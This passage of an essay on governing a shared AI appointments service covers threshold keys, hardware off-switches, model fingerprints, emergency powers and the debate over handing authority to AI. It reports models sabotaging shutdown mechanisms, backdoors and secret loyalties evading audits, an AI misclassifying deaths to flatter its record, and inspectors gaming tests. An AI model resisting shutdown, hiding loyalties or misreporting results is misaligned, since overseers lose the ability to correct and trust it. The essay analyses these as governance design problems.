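where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions out of nine. Adding the results for six, seven, eight and nine regions gives about 73 per cent. If each region would join an abuse with probability 0.1, the same calculation gives about 0.006 per cent, or 1 in 16,000.

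| Keys needed | A proper request passes | An abuse passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.998% | 61% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 73% | 0.006% |
| 7 | 46% | 0.0003% |
| 9 | 4% | 0.0000001% |

Requiring six keys makes sense for retraining, where refusing a good request causes some delay but approving a bad one could do lasting harm. Three keys suit a short halt, because missing a real danger may be much worse than losing a few days. Letting any single region halt the system would make wrongful halts likely. Forethought's plan to give every founding country a shutdown switch leaves open whether one country could use its switch alone.

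### When nine keys act like one

These figures depend on the regions deciding independently. Suppose that in one case out of twenty, a crisis or a powerful lobby puts pressure on all nine at once, and each then has a 70 per cent chance of joining an abuse. In the other nineteen cases, the chance is 6.8 per cent. Each region's average chance of joining is still about 10 per cent, but at least six of them now join about 3.6 per cent of the time, more than 500 times as often as if they decided independently.

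Using the same AI adviser could do even more damage, as could using a single model behind many AI delegates. If all nine regions follow the adviser's advice, eight of the keys add no protection. The adviser might even be the shared system itself, which would then influence decisions about its own retraining.

The regions could reduce this risk by hiring separate experts, using AI models from different developers, and recording their decisions before seeing each other's. They could also give some keys to other kinds of holder, such as a court or a panel of patients, because a lobby that can pressure nine regional governments may have less influence over a judge.

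### Splitting the key or the model

Forethought would encrypt the model weights, if this proves technically feasible, and allow decryption only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. The mathematics for splitting a key is well established. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The organiser draws the line y = 7 + 4x and gives each person one of the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two people can redraw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person alone can't find the key, because lines through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. A six-of-nine rule uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

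A split key protects the weights in storage, but ordinary computers need readable weights to run the model. Once six regions have unlocked them, whoever controls those computers may be able to make a copy that works without any keys. The key can also be lost. If four regions destroyed their shares, the other five could never unlock the weights again. Backups of the shares would prevent this, but would give thieves more places to steal them from.

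Other methods keep the model divided while it is in use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term shared model governance for arrangements in which every party must agree before anyone can train or run the model.

One approach gives each party a different part of the weights, so every request has to pass through all the parties' computers. One cryptographic method lets computers work on encrypted numbers, and another lets them work on shares that reveal nothing individually. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) ruled out both methods for training large networks because they needed far too much extra computation. Researchers have since made them faster, but no leading developer is known to run its main model this way. Parties can also defeat the share-based method by colluding. If every party has to agree, any one of them can stop the system,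 as in the nine-key row of the table.

### Switches in several countries

Shutdown switches may not be enough to stop the United States from taking over Forethought's project. If each site holds a complete copy of the model, switching off the data centres abroad leaves the American half running. Soldiers who seized a building could also cut the cable that carries the stop signal.

A safer switch would stop the computers unless permission kept arriving. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each AI chip. Each circuit controls some essential function and works as follows:

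1. When the chip is switched on, the circuit has an allowance of zero and blocks its function.
2. It produces a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls with every operation until it reaches zero again.

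A group could share control of an AI system's chips through licences that the chips need in order to run, with each licence requiring signatures from six of nine members. Circuits built into each chip would check the licence, and a thief would have to disable most of them without breaking the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An army that seized the data centre could use the chips only until the licences ran out.

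Petrie suggests licences that last several days, so that a broken network does not disable the chips. But a three-day licence could let a dangerous system run for three more days, so the regions would still need a faster way to stop it. Anyone who stole enough signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and destroying all the keys could disable the chips permanently. Older chips without the licensing circuits could still run a stolen copy of the model.

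*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI through hardware. Some already work. Cloud companies keep records of who uses which chips, and electricity meters can reveal a large computing site, though not whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation. Software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative tests, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people trying to hide their work.

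The tools that a treaty would need most are the least mature. When Ansari assessed chips that reliably measure and report how much computation they do, no working prototype existed. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide adoption another four years. If development started in late 2026, the chips would become common between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari also thinks developers should aim to make tampering visible rather than impossible. That would help only if the other treaty members could respond when they detected tampering.

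### Is this the model that members approved?

When the regions approve a model, they can record its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from all its weights that changes if even one weight changes. Independent inspectors could then compare the running model's fingerprint with the approved one. Some current chips can sign a report of the software they have loaded, so inspectors wouldn't have to rely on the operator's word.

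The operator could change the system's behaviour without changing the model's weights, by altering its written instructions, the records it can search or the software that carries out its decisions. For example, the operator could make the appointments service put the ministry's critics last by adding one instruction. The regions would therefore need to approve and check all of these parts as well as the weights.

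Somebody could also have planted a fault in the approved model during training. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish a backdoor, which responds to a trigger such as a particular phrase, from a secret loyalty, which leads a model to pursue somebody's interests across many situations without a fixed trigger. A region that supplied the training data might teach the model to favour its own hospitals whenever specialists were scarce. Every fingerprint would still match, because all nine regions had approved the compromised model.

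Planting a backdoor may take very little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to backdoor models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the awareness and independence needed for the most sophisticated secret loyalties, but might soon acquire both.

Some researchers recommend securing the computers used for training, checking the data, examining the finished model and monitoring it in use, but they consider all four defences underdeveloped. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that narrow loyalties could escape tests based only on a model's answers, but that monitoring the training data helped. The regions should therefore have inspectors present from the start of training, when they can still see what goes into the model.

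### Stopping quickly and changing slowly

A fast stop can cut off more users than intended. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a way around the safeguards but published no specific national-security finding. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method.

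In July, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to suspend or shut down a system after certain incidents. The developer could appeal within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force during the appeal. Congress had not passed the bill by October. The bill sets no time limit on an order, whereas Perez would have each order state the conditions for restarting the system and expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary.

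An expiry date offers little protection if the same people can easily renew their own powers. American presidents have kept renewing the national emergency over Iran since it was first declared in 1979. South Africa's constitution makes renewal harder over time. Parliament can first extend a state of emergency by a simple majority, but later extensions need 60 per cent. In the appointments service, three regions could halt a version for three days, five could extend the halt to two weeks, and it would take seven to extend it further.

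Emergency powers could also be limited to stopping the system. If a group could retrain the model during an emergency, it would have a reason to declare one. The regions could require the usual six votes for retraining, however urgent the situation seemed.

The regions also need to decide what happens when they cannot agree. After a halt expires, the service could return to the last version that six regions had approved before the disputed one. A proposed new version would stay out of use. If fewer than five regions renewed permission to run the service, it could handle only urgent bookings instead of shutting down. But if only four regions recognise a real danger, the service may restart too soon.

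People may hesitate to stop a system even when they have the power to. Perez cites research showing that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. If the regions were equally reluctant, a rule that let any one of nine halt the system would work only 24 per cent of the time. Permission that expires automatically helps because the system then stops without anyone having to act first.

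The system might interfere with attempts to stop it. Perez describes tests in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. In another case, an agent shut itself down and gave its privileges to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. The tests were artificial, but both results suggest that a mechanism separate from the system should check who sent a stop command and carry it out.

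### Changing the rules without lock-in or capture

If rules are too hard to change, one member can stop the others from fixing an old mistake. The first American constitution required all thirteen states to approve amendments, and in 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked a tax the national government badly needed. Rules that are too easy to change can let a temporary majority make itself permanent. In 2010 Hungary's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats with about 53 per cent of the vote, which allowed it to adopt a new constitution the next year without the opposition's support.

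Sweden requires parliament to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. Requiring two votes a year apart to change the rules of the appointments service would likewise give patients and regional voters time to object. The regions would have to apply the same threshold to changes in the amendment rule itself. Otherwise, a smaller majority could first lower the threshold and then change everything else.

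Members can also agree to review the rules on a fixed date, as in the draft treaty for an Intelsat for AGI. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. For a treaty limiting AI training, Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limits. However, if developers and lobbyists know the end date, developers can prepare for a race and lobbyists can time their pressure.

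Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time it took to build the fastest frontier data centre so far. If a region left the appointments service, the others would have to encrypt the weights again with a new key, because they could not force it to delete its old share. They would also have to decide whether to change the threshold of six votes out of eight. Neither step would help if the region had already copied the weights.

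### When stopping would harm patients

An abrupt halt can cause the kind of harm it is supposed to prevent. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, where cutting the power suddenly may cause an explosion or release poisonous gas, so trained staff shut it down in a set order. The appointments service could first stop changing existing bookings, then send each clinic its list for the next two weeks, pass urgent referrals to staff and then switch off the model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests an off switch with several levels, which could stop different activities or stop them for different lengths of time.

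Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while an AI system is off. Suppose staff can handle 40,000 urgent bookings a day without the model, compared with the usual 200,000. After a week, 1.12 million patients would be waiting for a booking. If clinics could then see 10 per cent more patients than usual, they would clear the backlog in eight weeks. Urgent patients would be safe, but many others would be in pain for longer.

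Fear of such delays could keep regions from approving a stop even if every switch worked. Suppose nine regions decide independently, and this fear lowers each one's chance of approving a justified halt from 70 per cent to 30 per cent. The chance that at least six approve would fall from 73 per cent to 2.5 per cent. If only three approvals were needed, the chance would still be 54 per cent. An operator could therefore gain power by making the service harder to replace, without changing any votes or keys.

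The regions can limit this dependence before a crisis. Clinics could practise booking appointments without the system one day every three months. Patients could keep copies of their records where the model cannot access them. The service could also wait a day before carrying out cancellations or deleting records, except where delay would be dangerous, so that stopping the system late would still prevent some harm.

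An older model could handle more bookings than staff could, but it might share the fault that led to the halt, particularly if it was trained on the same data. The regions would need to test it separately and keep some staff who could work without either model. These precautions would cost money every year, and a ministry looking for savings might cut them first. The regions could prevent that by including the drills and minimum staffing in the rules that take seven votes to change.

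## Should the system govern, or only serve those who govern?

Shared keys, drills and minimum staffing are meant to keep people in charge of an AI system. In the autumn of 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued about whether that is the right goal. Some think human interests would be safer if AI systems held lasting authority over armies, laws or whole governments. Both sides call giving AI systems such authority a handover.

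### Five kinds of handover

In October, the essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea of handing control to aligned AIs. *AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026) explains that Alexander distinguishes this idea from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of Earth even if human interests suffer. Supporters of handover still put human interests first, but think aligned AIs in control may serve them best.

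Alexander sees the state as a provider of services such as public order and redistribution. If machines could do these jobs better, he sees no more reason to keep human legislators than human refuse collectors. But a government is harder to dismiss than a town's refuse collectors, because it commands the police and helps to write the rules for its own removal.

He makes five proposals, starting with the weakest. "Kemalist AI" leaves elected politicians in office but gives them AI soldiers loyal to democracy rather than to any person. Under "President Claude", a constitutional amendment would let an exceptionally able and honest AI run for president against human candidates. "Parliament of Angels" is the direct democracy of personal AI delegates described earlier. "Night Watchman" shares its name with the political theorists' term for a state that only protects people from violence, theft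 and fraud. The last is "God", and *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) quotes the only instruction this AI would need: "Please arrange the universe as you see fit."

An elected AI could lose the next election, but an AI that had received that last instruction might never have to consult anyone again.

### Why obedient armies are dangerous

Alexander's strongest argument is that AI could free a would-be dictator from needing human workers and soldiers. An AI army that always obeys has to take orders from somebody. If it obeys the president, the president can seize power at any time. If the president, the head of the legislature and the military chiefs must all agree, they can seize power together and share it. Giving every citizen an AI to earn a living would not help, because those AIs could not stop an army.

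More keyholders would make a conspiracy harder, but six of nine regions could still conspire. Alexander can imagine requiring half of all voters to approve each military order with their own digital keys, but he doubts that any country would adopt this rule. It would also slow the response to a missile attack. He concludes that the last safeguard has to be the AI soldiers' own values. They would obey an elected government but refuse to help it end democracy. He points out that democracies already depend on their human soldiers believing in democracy, so he sees this as a more final version of an existing arrangement.

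He also argues that defenders of democracy have to defeat every attempt at dictatorship, because one success is enough to end democracy. Suppose each new government has a 2 per cent chance of seizing permanent power, and a new government takes office every four years. Democracy would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting a century (0.98²⁵), but only a 13 per cent chance of lasting four centuries (0.98¹⁰⁰).

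The same calculation can count against AI soldiers. If the army trains a new model every year, and each has a 2 per cent chance of having the wrong loyalties, the chance that every model has had the right ones falls to 13 per cent after a century. The army could stop replacing its models, but then any mistake in the first one would be permanent. Whoever chooses the soldiers' values and trains them could also give them a secret loyalty. The soldiers' values can therefore protect the public only if the public can trust whoever controls the training.

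The name "Kemalist AI" recalls a troubling precedent in Turkey, where the army saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded in 1923. The army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and the regime that followed the first coup hanged the former prime minister, Adnan Menderes. Both times the army eventually restored elections, but under a new constitution drawn up while it held power. Soldiers loyal to a constitution rather than office-holders may decide for themselves what the constitution requires.

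### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A more modest proposal would have AI systems refuse illegal orders without making them guardians of the state. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes roles, such as government work, should be loyal to their principals only within the law. If the law forbade political discrimination, the appointments service would refuse a minister's order to put critics at the back of the queue. It would have no power to dismiss the minister or set its own order for the queue.

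A system that can only refuse orders is less dangerous than one that can give them, but refusing can also do harm. An AI army that wrongly judged an order illegal during an invasion could lose the war. An army that only refused orders would not remove a president who stayed in office after losing an election, so police officers acting for a court would still have to do that.

A law-following system also protects people only as well as the law does. If Parliament let the ministry rank patients by "civic conduct", the appointments service would obey. An AI bus driver that followed the law in Montgomery, Alabama, in December 1955 would have ordered Rosa Parks to give up her seat to a white passenger. Federal courts ended bus segregation there the following year, after a boycott and a lawsuit by women mistreated on the buses. Law-following AI could even strengthen an abusive government by helping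 it police an illegal protest while refusing to help the protesters.

A constitution that is hard to amend would give some protection against a temporary majority. The public would also need to see the complete text the AI follows, because otherwise its developer could add secret exceptions.

Somebody then has to interpret the text. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The constitution allows martial law only in a serious national emergency. Many of the soldiers held back, and within three hours 190 members of parliament had voted to end it. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 and credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their duties half-heartedly. The court took four months to decide, but AI soldiers would have had to judge the order that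 night.

Designers could make that judgement easier with a simple rule, such as never entering a parliament by force without a court's permission. But no list of forbidden acts would cover everything, because a very capable AI could find options that legislators had not imagined. For example, it might end a protest by sending each protester a different, carefully chosen message, and a law against excessive force might not apply.

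If an AI interprets the law, its developer gains influence over what the law means. *AI #191* quotes the economist Robin Hanson's warning that powerful people will press AI companies to slant AI systems in important positions. It also argues that replacing jurors with AI would miss the purpose of a jury, which is partly to protect people from an overly strict reading of the law. It suggests a human jury that can consult AI systems and deliberately overrule them. This arrangement would work less well on a battlefield than in a trial, because there may be no time to consult anyone.

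### The critics and their alternatives

Leaders of AI companies have mostly spoken against handover. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that executives were criticising the view, which sources described as common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. These executives work for Anthropic's competitors, so they have a commercial reason to make it look bad. But a 2023 slide, made public through litigation, described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

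Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He has compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have long claimed that it makes better decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he argued, people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency. He distinguished governing from particular jobs that an AI might do largely by itself, such as driving a car or designing a drug.

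*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects, like Lazar and Pascal, that the public should first have decided whether to build AGI. It also quotes two statements by Amodei. In February 2026, he said representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but not yet, because legislatures are too slow. In September, he told CBS he could accept "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, though this would take years to arrange. Until then, Anthropic would keep the final decision.

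Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams. He wants technology that gives everyone more agency. The statistician Will Fithian replied that Wang had neither offered to slow Meta's work nor asked the government to intervene.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that a handover could also happen without anyone choosing it. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives Dean Ball's personal views, describes a similar process in which competition pushes owners to remove human managers who slow their AI systems down. Ball thinks many people in the industry silently accept this end to human primacy. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has rejected that view.

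It is hard to know how many people hold this view. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who did not want AI to rule but thought the only other possible outcome, once superintelligence existed, was that everyone would die. Parekh reports her estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies accepts some form of handover, but this is a rough impression, because she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks.

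Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants humans to keep control with the help of trusted AI systems. These would monitor other systems and stay more capable than any misaligned ones, which would never become strong enough to endanger the world. He thinks people would quickly lose control on the present path. His plan also depends on limiting how fast AI improves, and nobody has yet shown a good way to set or enforce that limit.

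Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI #197* that rejecting handover is not itself a plan. He considers most of the alternatives unstable or even worse, and the only clear exception he sees is not building superintelligent AI. This is also an answer to Alexander, because a country that never built either obedient armies or armies with their own values would not have to choose between them. Rival countries would have to refrain too, because otherwise at least one of them would have a strong reason to go ahead.

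### Rost's six tests

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a limited handover of power to a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human institution. The AI has authority over only one area, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. Local and national governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must regularly decide whether to renew it. Rost assumes that the AI sincerely tries to do its job.

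He tests this arrangement on six dimensions, treating each as a necessary condition.

| Dimension | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can somebody see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
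| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest and limit its power? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels cannot? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Institutional resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |

The subsidiarity failure could happen without the AI seizing power. If a national appointments service worked well, parliament might agree to let it run hospital staffing too, and then ambulances. During an epidemic, it might exceed its powers and receive approval afterwards. Rost thinks independent judges enforcing a clear mandate could limit this expansion. To improve resilience, he suggests replacing the single AI with several systems that check one another.

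Human institutions can be weak in one respect without failing in others. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, for example, but legislators can still question its head and refuse to reappoint them. Rost argues that these separate checks would weaken together under a far more capable AI, because they all depend on people being able to judge its work.

Rost's finding on legitimacy depends on whether an AI's reasoning is hidden or impossible for people to understand. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, although its developer kept the method secret. Disclosing the method would have solved that problem, but disclosure would not help if no human could follow an AI's reasoning. Rost expects this to be true of a superintelligent AI, but accepts that if its reasoning were merely hidden, better tools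 for inspecting AI could solve the problem.

Rost also considers the objection that he guaranteed a negative result by taking his tests from democratic theory. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for human institutions, so they are not designed to reject everything. But someone who judges governments only by how well people live under them could still ask why an AI must pass all six tests.

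### Expertise, service and unchecked power

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring from someone's expertise that they have a right to rule. A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking, but that does not entitle her to lock up his cigarettes. In Estlund's theory, a claim to authority also needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

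This is a strong objection to an AI that takes power because it is cleverer, but a weaker one to Alexander's elected AI president, whose authority would come from the election. The objection would be strong again if the AI used its superior knowledge as a reason to cancel the next election.

Joseph Raz's account of authority offers the most promising philosophical defence of AI authority. Raz treats authority as a service that is legitimate when following its instructions helps people act on reasons they already have. For example, a patient who takes several medicines does better by following a pharmacist's instructions than by working out every interaction herself. Raz adds that some matters are more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly, and choosing whom to marry may be one of them.

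Rost thinks people would still need to judge the authority's record, which a very capable AI could distort. Suppose a region that uses an AI health service has 52 avoidable deaths for every 100,000 people, and a similar region without one has 50. If the AI also classifies the deaths and records 12 of the 52 as unavoidable, its region appears safer, with 40. People could correct this by having somebody else classify the deaths. Correcting the comparison might be much harder if the AI had changed how people lived in both regions, because there would no longer be a fair baseline.

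Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of unchecked power over a person, whether or not anyone uses that power. A slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still not free, because he depends on the master staying kind. Likewise, an AI could run every hospital fairly for fifty years and still dominate the patients if they had no means of stopping it.

Pettit's argument applies equally to humans who command an obedient AI army, so it does not settle the dispute in their favour. Alexander could reply that AI soldiers unable to support a dictator would give citizens more freedom in Pettit's sense than soldiers who obey anyone in office. Citizens would still be subject to the soldiers' judgement unless they could correct it. Rost thinks AI authority might be defensible if the system's structure reliably prevented arbitrary interference, however capable the AI was, but nobody has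 yet shown how to do this.

### Could other AI systems do the checking?

Rost's central premise is that theories of government assume rulers and the people they govern have broadly similar cognitive abilities. This would be too strong if it applied to every individual. Most voters can't check a central bank's forecasts, but they can rely on economists outside the bank who can. The governed may therefore only need access to someone they trust who can judge the ruler, and that could be another AI.

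Rost accepts that his test covers only a single governing AI, and that several systems with different objectives might do better, particularly on resilience and non-domination. Parekh expects billions of AIs to work for eight billion people, instead of one or two AIs running everything. If these AIs belonged to different people and came from different developers, some could examine a governing AI's decisions and explain any faults they found.

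*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a 2024 paper by Akbir Khan and colleagues, gives this reply some support. In its experiment, people answered questions about stories they had not read. Two language models that had read the story argued for opposite answers and could support their claims with verified quotations. People chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after these debates, compared with 60 per cent without help. However, they would have understood the stories if they had been able to read them, so the experiment shows that debate can make up for missing information, but not that it can make incomprehensible reasoning clear.

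People can sometimes check work they do not understand. A simple program can verify every step of a mathematical proof that is too long for anyone to read. This kind of check cannot settle whether a queue is fair. An AI inspector could recalculate the queue under another rule, but the assembly would still have to choose between the rules.

When two AI inspectors disagree, people could decide which to trust by hiding 100 unfair delays in a set of old appointment records and asking both inspectors to find them. An inspector that found 95 would deserve more trust than one that found 60. But a dishonest inspector might behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Inspectors trained on the same data could also miss the same faults, or cooperate with the system they were supposed to check.

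Other AI systems therefore weaken Rost's premise but do not remove it. They could make a governing AI more accountable and leave society less exposed if one system failed. They could also help with legitimacy if their explanations were accurate and people could understand them. They do less for non-domination, because inspectors that can overrule the governing AI also have power over the public. Citizens would need to be able to replace the inspectors and stop the whole arrangement without any AI's permission.

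The appointments service could have real authority on those terms. Parliament could let it decide the order of the queue for two years, while inspectors chosen and paid by the districts checked its work. Its authority would then end unless the districts voted to renew it. The districts would have to keep enough receptionists and records to run the queue themselves if they did not renew it.
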